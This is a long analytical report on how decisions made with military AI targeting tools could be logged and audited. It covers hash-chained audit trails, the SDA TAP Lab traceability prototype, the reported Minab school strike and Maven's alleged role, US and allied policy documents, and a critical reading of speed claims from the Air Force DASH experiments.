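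Suppose that at 10:04:20 a second analyst wrote in a chat window that the truck looked like a fuel tanker. If the chat does not feed the log, all eight fingerprints will still match even though the objection is missing. Numbering the entries reveals a deleted entry, but not an event that was never logged. Investigators can look for unlogged events by comparing the log with independent records, such as chat messages or aircraft data. If crews struck 40 targets and the log holds 38 approvals, investigators need to explain two strikes.

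It is harder to check whether a record is true, because that requires evidence from outside the whole process. If the yard became a market a year ago, the hash chain still preserves the false label "military storage". In peacetime, evaluators can sometimes arrange to know the right answer. Space Systems Command, which buys and develops systems for the US Space Force, describes an experiment in which a company tracked objects that a rocket had released into orbit. The evaluators used data from the launch itself "as truth" to grade the results. For a strike in enemy territory, comparable evidence may arrive months later or never.

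### Units out of contact, secret sources and suppliers' models

A unit that loses its radio link has to keep its own log and send it later. Every entry therefore needs two times, one for the event and one for its arrival in the central log. Otherwise a decision made at 10:05 may appear to date from 13:40, when the link came back. When the entries arrive, the central log can store the latest fingerprint of the unit's chain, which protects them from undetected changes after that. Changes made during the hours without contact may still go undetected. Proving which of two disconnected units acted first requires comparing their clocks or finding a message that one sent to the other.

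When a source is classified, a reviewer with a lower clearance may receive the words "intercept confirms launcher" but not the intercept itself. The reviewer's log can hold a reference number and a fingerprint of the intercept, which an investigator with the right clearance can later compare with the original. If the hidden content is very short, such as "yes" or "no", the system has to add a random value before it calculates the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of both answers and see which one matches.

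When a military uses a commercial model, important records may belong to the supplier. A military that sees only the supplier's documents and a closed interface may be unable to reconstruct why the model changed, suppressed or refused an output, a danger Wei and Shu call "audit asymmetry". Another danger is "version drift", in which the supplier updates the model or its safety filters and the recommendations change. If the log identifies the model only by product name, an investigator who reruns the case six months later may be testing a different model.

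Wei and Shu want the state to own the software that sends requests to the models and logs what comes back. The software would record the model version, the instructions and any human intervention, and the military could keep a model at one version or return to an earlier one. Their paper is conceptual, reports no tests and promotes their own design, parts of which they keep secret. Even with a state-owned log, rerunning an old case would require a saved copy of the model. In Maven, by Military Times' account, that could involve two suppliers, Palantir for the platform and Anthropic for the language model.

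### The SDA TAP Lab prototype

The US Space Force has a prototype of such an audit trail. Its SDA TAP (space domain awareness tools, applications and processing) Lab in Colorado Springs is building Welder's Arc, a system that takes in observations of objects in orbit, assesses whether the objects are hostile and recommends responses. Companies, universities and government laboratories supply the algorithms, and the project had more than 80 participants in early 2025. Pratti, Bagchi and Latif (2025) explain in *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab’s Prototype Battle Management System* that the operator sees only the final recommendation. If one algorithm in the chain makes an error, neither the operator nor the engineers can easily find it.

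In the early design, algorithms sent data directly to each other. Now each one publishes its results as messages on a shared channel, the message bus, where other algorithms pick them up, so engineers can collect records in one place. Every message has its own identifier, a time, its provider's name, the data type, the data and a fingerprint. A traceability section lists the message's parents, which are the inputs it was derived from. For a parent inside the system, the section gives the message's type, identifier and fingerprint. For data from outside, it gives the address, the request details and a fingerprint of what came back.

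Pratti and colleagues print a sample message, timestamped 12:34:56 on 6 December 2024, from a step that calibrates a sensor's observation. The observation inside it has its own timestamp, which corresponds to 19:56:03 the evening before if it counts seconds in the usual Unix format. The values are only illustrative, but an evaluator who measured from the message's timestamp would miss more than 16 hours. The sample gives version numbers for the message and the data, but it has no separate field for the algorithm's version or settings, what an operator saw or what the operator decided. It records how data became a recommendation, and further entries would be needed to record the human part of the decision.

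The paper's example is a satellite breakup. When the system discovers a new object, an engineer can trace the discovery back, message by message, to the request that started the search for debris. The example illustrates the design and is not a measured test. Some algorithms were not yet on the message bus, and a database for the links between messages and a screen for exploring them were still under development.

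All three authors work for Space Protocol, the company that supplies the traceability software. The method comes from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework for tracing parts through manufacturing supply chains, in which each company's record links to the previous one. MITRE's *Breakthroughs in Trusted Space Data* (2025) presents the same work as a basis for machine learning that drafts courses of action for a commander. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, is a partner in the project, so its assessment is not independent.

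Later in 2025, Latif and colleagues described an expanded version. It places fingerprints of the messages on a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations hold jointly so that none can rewrite it alone. Because the records may have to last for decades, the design uses signatures that should withstand future quantum computers.

This second paper does report results, but they concern the detection of faulty outputs rather than the reconstruction of decisions. The team trained a model on six months of data, covering more than 100,000 tracks, to predict the quality scores that another program gives to estimated orbits. The predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the real scores. When the team fed in deliberately misleading data, the model flagged 94% of the abnormal results. The paper also claims that its software can reconstruct a chain of decisions within milliseconds from a million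 linked records, but it reports no measurement of this or of whether the reconstruction is correct. A direct test would plant known errors in recorded cases and measure how often and how quickly investigators found them using only the trail.

### What a perfect log would leave open

Entry 8 in the launcher's log proves that someone with the reviewer's credentials pressed "approve". Entry 7 shows that the video was open for 25 seconds, but not that the reviewer was watching it. The stated reason, "launcher visible", could have come from a reviewer who checked carefully or from one who typed it for every item. Logs can show that proper review did not happen, for example when nobody opened the source, but they are only weak evidence that it did.

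Similarly, the log records that the model gave the launcher 81%, but that score comes from a very large calculation, and storing it does not explain which features of the video produced it. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, made this point at a congressional hearing in September 2026, according to Military Times. An investigator who has the exact model and the original video can get some evidence about the cause by running experiments, such as masking the shed to see whether the score falls. This is possible only if someone decided beforehand to keep the model and the video. An article in The Space Review argues that the Pentagon should now specify what systems like Maven must be able to show about their reasoning.

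Asking a language model for an explanation afterwards is less reliable, because its answer is a new output, not a record of the earlier calculation. Latif and colleagues plan a chat interface that answers operators' questions about why the system made a recommendation. They acknowledge that it needs safeguards against invented answers, and they link each answer to the stored records so the operator can check it. The links help an operator confirm facts, such as which sensor supplied a track, but not the model's explanation of why the system recommended one option over others.

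### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead; UN and Iranian officials had earlier put the toll at 168 or more. At least 123 were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

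Little about the cause of the strike has been officially confirmed, and no official finding settles what part AI played. American military investigators said soon afterwards that US forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has not published the findings. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that an official still called the investigation ongoing in mid-October, though the story's sources say the report has been all but complete for months. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Washington denies this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

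The allegations about AI come mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials familiar with the unreleased investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account that the investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. According to that account, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that supplying accurate data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven.

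EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site, but this is a second-hand summary. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided on the attack. These accounts could all be true. Maven could have recommended a site recorded in its data as a base, and officers could have approved it believing the software would have caught an error.

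An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If that is right, an investigator who traced the approval back through Maven would reach the old database entry but find no link to the analyst's observation, because it was never an input. Every fingerprint could match, and the log could be complete for everything that passed through the targeting system, but it would still lack the information that mattered most.

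Recording the data's age could still have helped. If the strike relied on an image from before the wall went up, the time from observation to decision was roughly ten years or more, however fast the software ran. If the approval screen had shown when the data was last verified, the reviewer would have had a reason to ask for a newer image.

Logs could also provide evidence on the claim of over-reliance by showing whether anyone opened recent imagery before approving the target, and for how long. Investigators would have to ask the staff what they expected Maven to catch, because logs could not show that. They did interview service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

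More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier. 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu* reports that on 8 October more than 70 Democratic members of both chambers asked again for explanations of civilian casualties in Iran. Provenance records could largely show whether AI identified the school as a target. Whether a human verified the target is harder to establish, because an entry showing that someone opened an image does not prove that they compared it with the target description.

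The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to hand over its final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. The Pentagon controls when the House deadline takes effect, because the 30 days do not begin as long as officials describe the investigation as ongoing.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm records

Investigating one strike thoroughly is of limited use if nobody can compare it with others. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan included a shared data platform for incident reports, assessments and lessons learned. The Army had finished three of the five planned test releases, but user testing found the platform unusable, with serious problems in its data management and interfaces. The Army then stopped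 funding it, and it missed its planned start on 1 October 2025. The platform would have supported three of the nine purposes that federal law sets for the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

Military organisations reported for themselves which of the plan's 133 actions they had completed. A Pentagon policy official said the data in the tracking tool were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, objected that it had verified the reports and required documents as proof. The inspectors could not resolve the disagreement because officials had denied them access to the tool.

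The Inspector General also found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the confidence levels commanders need to identify a target positively. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology. Without a common standard, one command may accept "launcher, 81%" as sufficient identification while another orders a second look, and an investigator cannot tell from the confidence scores in their logs whether either approval met the required level. The instructions for assessing civilian harm also lacked minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult.

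Poor records caused problems even before Maven's recent growth. The report cites a 2021 review which found that Central Command had followed the rules for targeting before strikes, but that its records on civilian casualties were less reliable. Without complete and timely documents, the command could not show that its subordinate units had followed policy.

The inspectors finished their work in September 2025, five months before the Minab strike, so their report does not cover the strike or AI's part in it. An analysis in Just Security notes doubts about the political independence of the Inspector General's office after the administration dismissed its previous head. It adds that many of the report's findings agree with earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

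The centre has been developing an AI assistant that helps staff analyse the civilian population and buildings in an area. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce these assessments by 97%, according to The Intercept (2026). That figure does not measure whether the faster assessments were accurate. The Intercept also reports that work on the repository of civilian-harm information has stalled.

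## What do official documents require on speed and records?

Official documents on military AI differ in how binding they are. A federal law binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. A directive or instruction binds the department's staff, but the department's leaders can rewrite it and sometimes waive it. A strategy mainly sets aims, although it may also contain orders, and a press release imposes no requirements.

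None of the American documents in the table below sets a sensor-to-decision time. Some require records of how engineers built and tested an AI system. Only draft legislation would require keeping the data and reasoning behind the choice of a target, and it had not become law by late November 2026. The table introduces "traceable", one of the Pentagon's principles for AI, and Agent Network, a project that uses AI to prepare options for commanders.

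| Document | Weight | Time for decisions | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJADC2 capabilities document (October 2024) | High-level requirements | None in its 12 functions | None on decisions in its 12 functions |
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Binding, for weapon systems | None | Auditable technology and data sources |
| "Traceable" principle (2020) | Policy | None | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents |
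| Test instructions and AI test guidance (2020–2024) | Partly binding, partly advisory | None | Test plans and test data |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Aims, with some orders | None, but it orders cycle-time metrics | None on decisions |
| Agent Network announcement (2026) | Promotional | None, but it claims options "within seconds" | None |
| Senate defence bill, fiscal 2027 | Not law | None | Target selection data and logic; incidents |
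| House defence bill, fiscal 2027 | Not law | None | Incidents; the Pentagon would write rules on auditability |

### CJADC2 and the missing framework

The October 2024 capabilities document sorts CJADC2's 12 functions into four groups of three: awareness of the situation, planning, directing forces, and operating with allies. Some, such as generating courses of action and selecting the best one, are steps that AI is supposed to speed up. GAO's list gives no numerical target for any function, so a system could take ten seconds or ten hours to generate a course of action and still perform the function. Monitoring whether orders have achieved their objectives requires some record of results, but no function requires a record of how a commander reached a decision.

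The earlier goal of connecting every sensor to every shooter could be measured by, for example, the number of connections or the sensor-to-shooter time. Twelve functions need at least twelve measures, and GAO found no framework that provides them. It reviewed the department's strategy, implementation plan, technical designs and campaign plans for CJADC2, and concluded that they neither guide investment nor track progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The department had requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025 without an agreed way to measure what the money was achieving.

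Nearly all of these documents have classified parts, so a classified annex may set a decision time that outsiders cannot see. GAO describes the campaign plans as having "time-bound" goals, but those goals are for developing capabilities, not for how quickly people make decisions with them.

In April 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide investment and measure progress, find a way to share lessons from experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles to CJADC2. The Pentagon agreed with the second and third recommendations but only partially with the first, saying that its existing process for managing related investments together would let the Secretary of Defense judge progress. That process was not yet fully working for CJADC2. GAO accepted that the process could largely meet the recommendation if it included clear guidance and an accurate way to track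 progress. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open, and GAO has yet to confirm what the Pentagon has done about them.

The other two recommendations also affect measurement. GAO found that the Pentagon's experiments had no common vocabulary or guidance, so two teams could measure time between different start and end events without noticing. Secrecy was one of the obstacles. Officials told GAO that the services can classify data but lack the authority to move it between classification levels, and that this contributes to some of the longest delays in sharing. A log would record such a delay as transmission or waiting time, and a faster AI model would not shorten it. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that solving such problems was beyond their remit.

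### Directive 3000.09 and the "traceable" principle

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main binding rule on human judgment over weapons. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition.

The directive contains one time limit. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time frame that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. This limits how long a machine may act after a person activates it, but sets no minimum or maximum time for the person's decision. On records, the directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, but it does not list the entries that a log of each approval should contain.

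For decision support, a bigger limitation is that the directive governs weapon systems. It applies when a missile's own software finds and tracks targets, but separate planning software appears to fall largely outside it.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for rewriting the January 2023 version. That period ended on 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced it.

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles saying that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents, so it deals mostly with how people develop a system. A supplier could keep excellent records of the images that trained the launcher detector but none of what the reviewer saw at 10:04. An investigator needs both,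 because the development records help explain why the model gave the launcher 81%, and the decision log shows what the officer did with that score.

### Rules for testing and buying AI

Principles affect a system only if its buyers have to act on them. The Pentagon directs programmes to use its Software Acquisition Pathway if they mainly deliver software. The pathway is a set of rules for planning, buying and updating software in short cycles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway and related policies give a programme office enough direction to buy AI.

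Lugo and Davis devised a hypothetical programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals into recommendations for a human operator. They traced it through the planning phase, checking which documents the office would have to write and what the rules required in each. They repeated this for an ordinary flight-planning program to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the rules. For each of five subjects, they rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

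Testing was the only subject rated explicit. The Pentagon's general instruction on testing calls for continuous tests and automated data collection, but it has little on systems whose outputs vary. Supplementary guidance issued in 2024 by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) covers performance criteria for such systems and ways to establish the conditions under which they work. The rating therefore holds only if the programme office finds and uses the supplement. An office that misses it may test a targeting model like ordinary software and not learn how the model performs in conditions such as snow.

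The rules are strong on computer security but only partly cover traceability, because they do not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, settings, model weights and other software. In the launcher example, the log entry "detection model 3.2" is of little use if nobody can establish what that version contained. After a wrong identification, the office might be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, poisoned training data or a compromised model, or to return to a version that worked. Normal version control was generally enough for the flight planner.

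Human oversight was also rated partial. Existing guidance covers accountability and limits on a system's intended use, but the pathway does not include these in its required documents, reviews or decision criteria. A programme could therefore pass its planning reviews without anyone asking how much time an operator will have to examine each recommendation. Data governance and the management of systems after delivery were rated partial too. For management after delivery, this was partly because there is no clear rule for when a decline in performance should trigger retraining.

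These ratings are the judgments of one of the paper's authors, who has experience in defence acquisition and did the coding alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would agree. The study also covers only planning for an imaginary programme, and real offices may do more or less than the rules require. Its documents were collected in November 2025, shortly before a new strategy changed the department's priorities.

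### The January 2026 AI strategy

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also been called since September 2025. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy creates seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months.

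The memorandum requires the CDAO to create metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" and to report on them every month. Deployment velocity presumably means how quickly software reaches its users. Operational cycle time could mean either the time to complete a decision loop, which would be close to sensor-to-decision time, or the time to collect users' feedback and issue an update. The surrounding passage is about learning and adoption, which suggests the second meaning.

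Separate metrics will measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. Hegseth wants to base future funding decisions mainly on these metrics. Measuring mission impact could correct for a narrow focus on speed, but usage is easier to measure. A tool would score well on usage if reviewers opened it 500 times a day, even if they approved its output without reading it. The memorandum does not require a metric for the quality of human review.

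The strategy's clearest time limit applies to suppliers. The CDAO must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Frequent replacement makes it more important to log exactly which model version produced each recommendation. It also complicates before-and-after comparisons, because a centre that gets faster between March and June may have changed its model several times, along with its procedures and staff.

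The strategy also weakens the department's existing rules. It lists testing and certification as possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. As written, this authority could extend to the Pentagon's own instructions on testing. The CDAO must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. None of this repeals the traceability principle, but it is unclear how much weight the principle will have when it slows a project.

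The memorandum has no rule about who must review a target or for how long. It requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and sets a 180-day deadline for adding the standard wording. That clause prevents suppliers from imposing their own limits on lawful military use, but it does not specify which decisions a person must make.

### What the Agent Network announcement claims

Agent Network is the pace-setting project most relevant to sensor-to-decision time. The CDAO runs it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and it builds on software from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds".

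That phrase covers at most the processing part of sensor-to-decision time, which in the launcher example was 20 seconds out of five minutes. The announcement also promises to greatly shorten the time between identifying a development and acting on it, but it gives no figure for that interval, no baseline and no test results.

The announcement is more specific about human control than the strategy behind it is. According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but the announcement includes no criteria for passing the tests and no commitment to keep a log. It is evidence that the Pentagon intends to keep a human approval step. The tests would have to show whether the person at that step can catch a bad option.

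### Congress's proposals for fiscal 2027

A requirement set by law would be harder to set aside, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. Congress usually sets such requirements through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises most defence spending. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 act contain more on human responsibility and records.

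The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that section 1647 applies to AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", meaning they can supervise the system's use of force and intervene or stop it, ensure it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, each requiring its own level of human judgment. Section 1653 would add regulations to keep every use of force under a clear human chain of command, and staff would be trained to question and override AI outputs.

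Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording comes from Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would write the directive's policy into law. If it passed, the Pentagon could no longer remove the requirement by revising the directive.

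Liang reports that the committee's text would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. Kelly's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would also cover "human operator actions", which Liang's summary does not list. The difference matters because nobody can calculate review time without a record of when the operator opened the item. Kelly's bill also softens its requirements with the phrase "maximum extent practicable", so programme managers might argue that detailed logging is impractical on a small drone.

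The Senate draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be very informative because they might include bad recommendations that a reviewer caught in time. But Just Security notes that few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of failures in how people and machines work together, such as over-reliance. If the software works as designed but an officer approves a wrong target because it was ranked first, staff may not report the case as a system failure. The Pentagon's operational test office would do most of the testing, but Liang reports that the department's own budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

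The House bill is less detailed. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would order another update of Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. That description would fit Maven's targeting functions. The updated directive would have to address human responsibility, auditability, traceability, testing and training, but the Pentagon would decide what each means in practice.

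Neither bill specifies how much time a reviewer needs. Just Security finds that the bills do not resolve the case of operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations under tight deadlines. The bills also give little guidance on which records an investigator would need to reconstruct a decision. A system might comply by storing little more than a confidence score and the approving officer's name.

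The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the bills as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 46 against and 50 of the required 60 in favour. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reports that negotiations were continuing on 28 November. It is unclear whether the full Senate had passed its own version by then or negotiators were working from the committee's draft.

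The AI provisions could therefore still change or disappear. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse. Legislators would then have to reintroduce the provisions.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is an internal directive, and its mandatory instructions bind the ministry's staff more firmly than a statement of principles would. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, and makes senior officers responsible for the technology's ethical risks. It focuses mainly on whether people can depend on a system throughout its life, and it sets no deadline for targeting decisions. The records it calls for mainly document how teams assessed and managed a system's risks.

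In 2021, NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI, including one on "explainability and traceability". The principles are a political commitment, and each country applies them through its own rules. They don't specify a decision time or which events to log. This could cause difficulties in a shared operations centre. If a British analyst opens a recommendation on NATO's version of Maven and an American officer approves the strike, the two countries need to agree in advance on whose log records each event and who may read it afterwards.

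## What have military experiments measured and found?

Much of the public data on AI and decision speed comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Reports on the three experiments held in 2025 put the gain at 7 times, 16 times, 400 times and "up to 90%". These figures measure different things, and none measures the time from a sensor's observation to a commander's approval. Nearly all come from Air Force press releases and interviews.

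### The Transformational Model

Each 2025 experiment tested one decision from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Col. Jonathan Zall of the Air Force developed in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information each one requires. Thirteen of the decisions belong to battle management, and the rest to command, planning and analysis. The model is a description of decisions, although some press reports call it an AI. The AI tools are separate programs that companies write to fit the model.

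Each battle management decision is an input to the next. For the missile launcher, "perceive actionable entity" determines whether and how to act on the truck. "Match effectors" then ranks the weapons that could carry out that action, and "generate battle courses of action" adds whatever else the attack needs, such as a jamming aircraft or a tanker.

Dividing the work this way lets a company write a tool for one decision within a week or two, and lets an evaluator compare people and software on the same narrow question. It also means a DASH result covers only a small part of the decision loop. The Air Force mainly uses the experiments to learn what software to buy later, so the developers keep improving their tools throughout the event. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes measurement harder because the tools and the operators' skill both change between runs.

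### DASH 1: deciding what to act on

In April 2025, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers met in Las Vegas to build tools for the "perceive actionable entity" decision. The possible actions ranged from striking an object to rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with only their existing tools, then worked through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software, according to the official press release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

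With the software, the average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The release does not give the times, so the fall could have been from seven minutes to one or from 70 seconds to ten. It also omits the events that started and stopped the clock and the number of participants, runs and decisions.

The order of the runs probably favoured the software. The battle managers worked without it first, so they had already practised on a similar problem by the time they used it. They had also been telling the developers how to improve the tools. Evaluators usually offset the effect of order by having half of the crews start with the software. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain, but practice and any difference in difficulty between the scenarios may each explain some of it.

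The seven-fold figure compares people who had the software with people who did not, while the other results compare the software with people. The software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools had doubled the number of dilemmas humans could address. That is a stronger claim, because software can respond to a dilemma without anyone having time to read the response.

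Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team, said machine errors were "on par with human error", but the release gives no error rate for either. If he meant equal error rates, the software produced about three times as many invalid solutions as the people did, and about three times as many valid ones. If he meant equal numbers of errors, the software was considerably more accurate.

### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

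Six companies and a military team built tools for the "match effectors" decision in July 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part, describes plans to measure how many decision opportunities the human-machine team recognised or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in them.

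The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives official results for speed, quantity and accuracy, but no figures for missed opportunities or operators' confidence. Leaving out missed opportunities can make the average time look shorter than it is, just as leaving out expired recommendations does.

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) is based on interviews and observation of part of the event. When an order to deal with a target appeared in the system, the software produced a ranked list of weapons that could carry it out, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose from the list. The companies tested their code in 45-minute simulations, and their staff often sat next to the battle managers to hear what needed fixing. Senior Airman Besner Carranza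 said the process took about ten minutes without AI and was much faster with it.

Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs DASH (and no relation to Anthropic's language model), said that the AI tools produced 10 courses of action in "roughly eight seconds". Human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used his figures to calculate that AI was 400 times faster:

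- staff: 960 seconds ÷ 3 plans = 320 seconds per plan
- AI: 8 seconds ÷ 10 plans = 0.8 seconds per plan
- gain: 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400

The figure of 400 comes from multiplying a gain in time by a gain in quantity. The full set of AI plans arrived 120 times sooner than the staff's and contained 3.3 times as many plans. A commander who needs only one good plan may get little from the extra ones. Ohlund, who took over the team from Cannon, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

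| What the figure compares | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per plan (General Claude's figures) | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |
| Time for the whole set of plans (General Claude's figures) | 960 seconds | 8 seconds | 120 times |
| Time for recommendations (Ohlund) | Not stated | Not stated | 16 times |

A 16-fold gain on 16 minutes would give one minute, not eight seconds. Ohlund may have averaged all the teams' results while the general described the fastest, or Ohlund's figure may include the time people took to choose from the list. The choice of end point would make a large difference, because the software took eight seconds to produce options that nobody had yet examined, whereas the staff had to think about their three plans to write them. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, so the Air Force presumably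 has times for both, but the official release gives only the machines' time of "less than ten seconds".

The numbers of options don't match either. According to the release, the machines generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams, and two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 solutions per problem, compared with the general's 10. The two counts probably cover different things. The general spoke of courses of action, although the experiment dealt with the narrower task of choosing weapons, and many of the 300 solutions may be small variations on the same idea.

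The release describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". General Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would block its view. A reviewer who knows the weapon only by name could easily miss such an error.

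Both accounts can be true, because matching human accuracy is a low standard if the humans make many mistakes. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, so it would have matched the battle managers if they also got 30% wrong. Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised its validity to more than 90%, but this is an estimate, not a test result. The release also doesn't explain how evaluators scored thousands of solutions, or whether they checked only a sample.

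### DASH 3: drafting whole plans

The third experiment, in September 2025, dealt with complete courses of action. Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. (SIGNAL Media dates DASH 2 to September and DASH 3 to December, but the Air Force's photo captions place them in July and September.) *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that only 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best tool.

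Ohlund said that the AI systems produced courses of action in under one minute and were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". These figures imply different gains. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, while getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95%. "Up to" makes the difference harder to explain, since 90% should then be the best case. Taken literally, 90% faster could even mean 1.9 times the speed, which would take ten minutes. The 90% may include some human work or use a different baseline, but the release gives no explanation.

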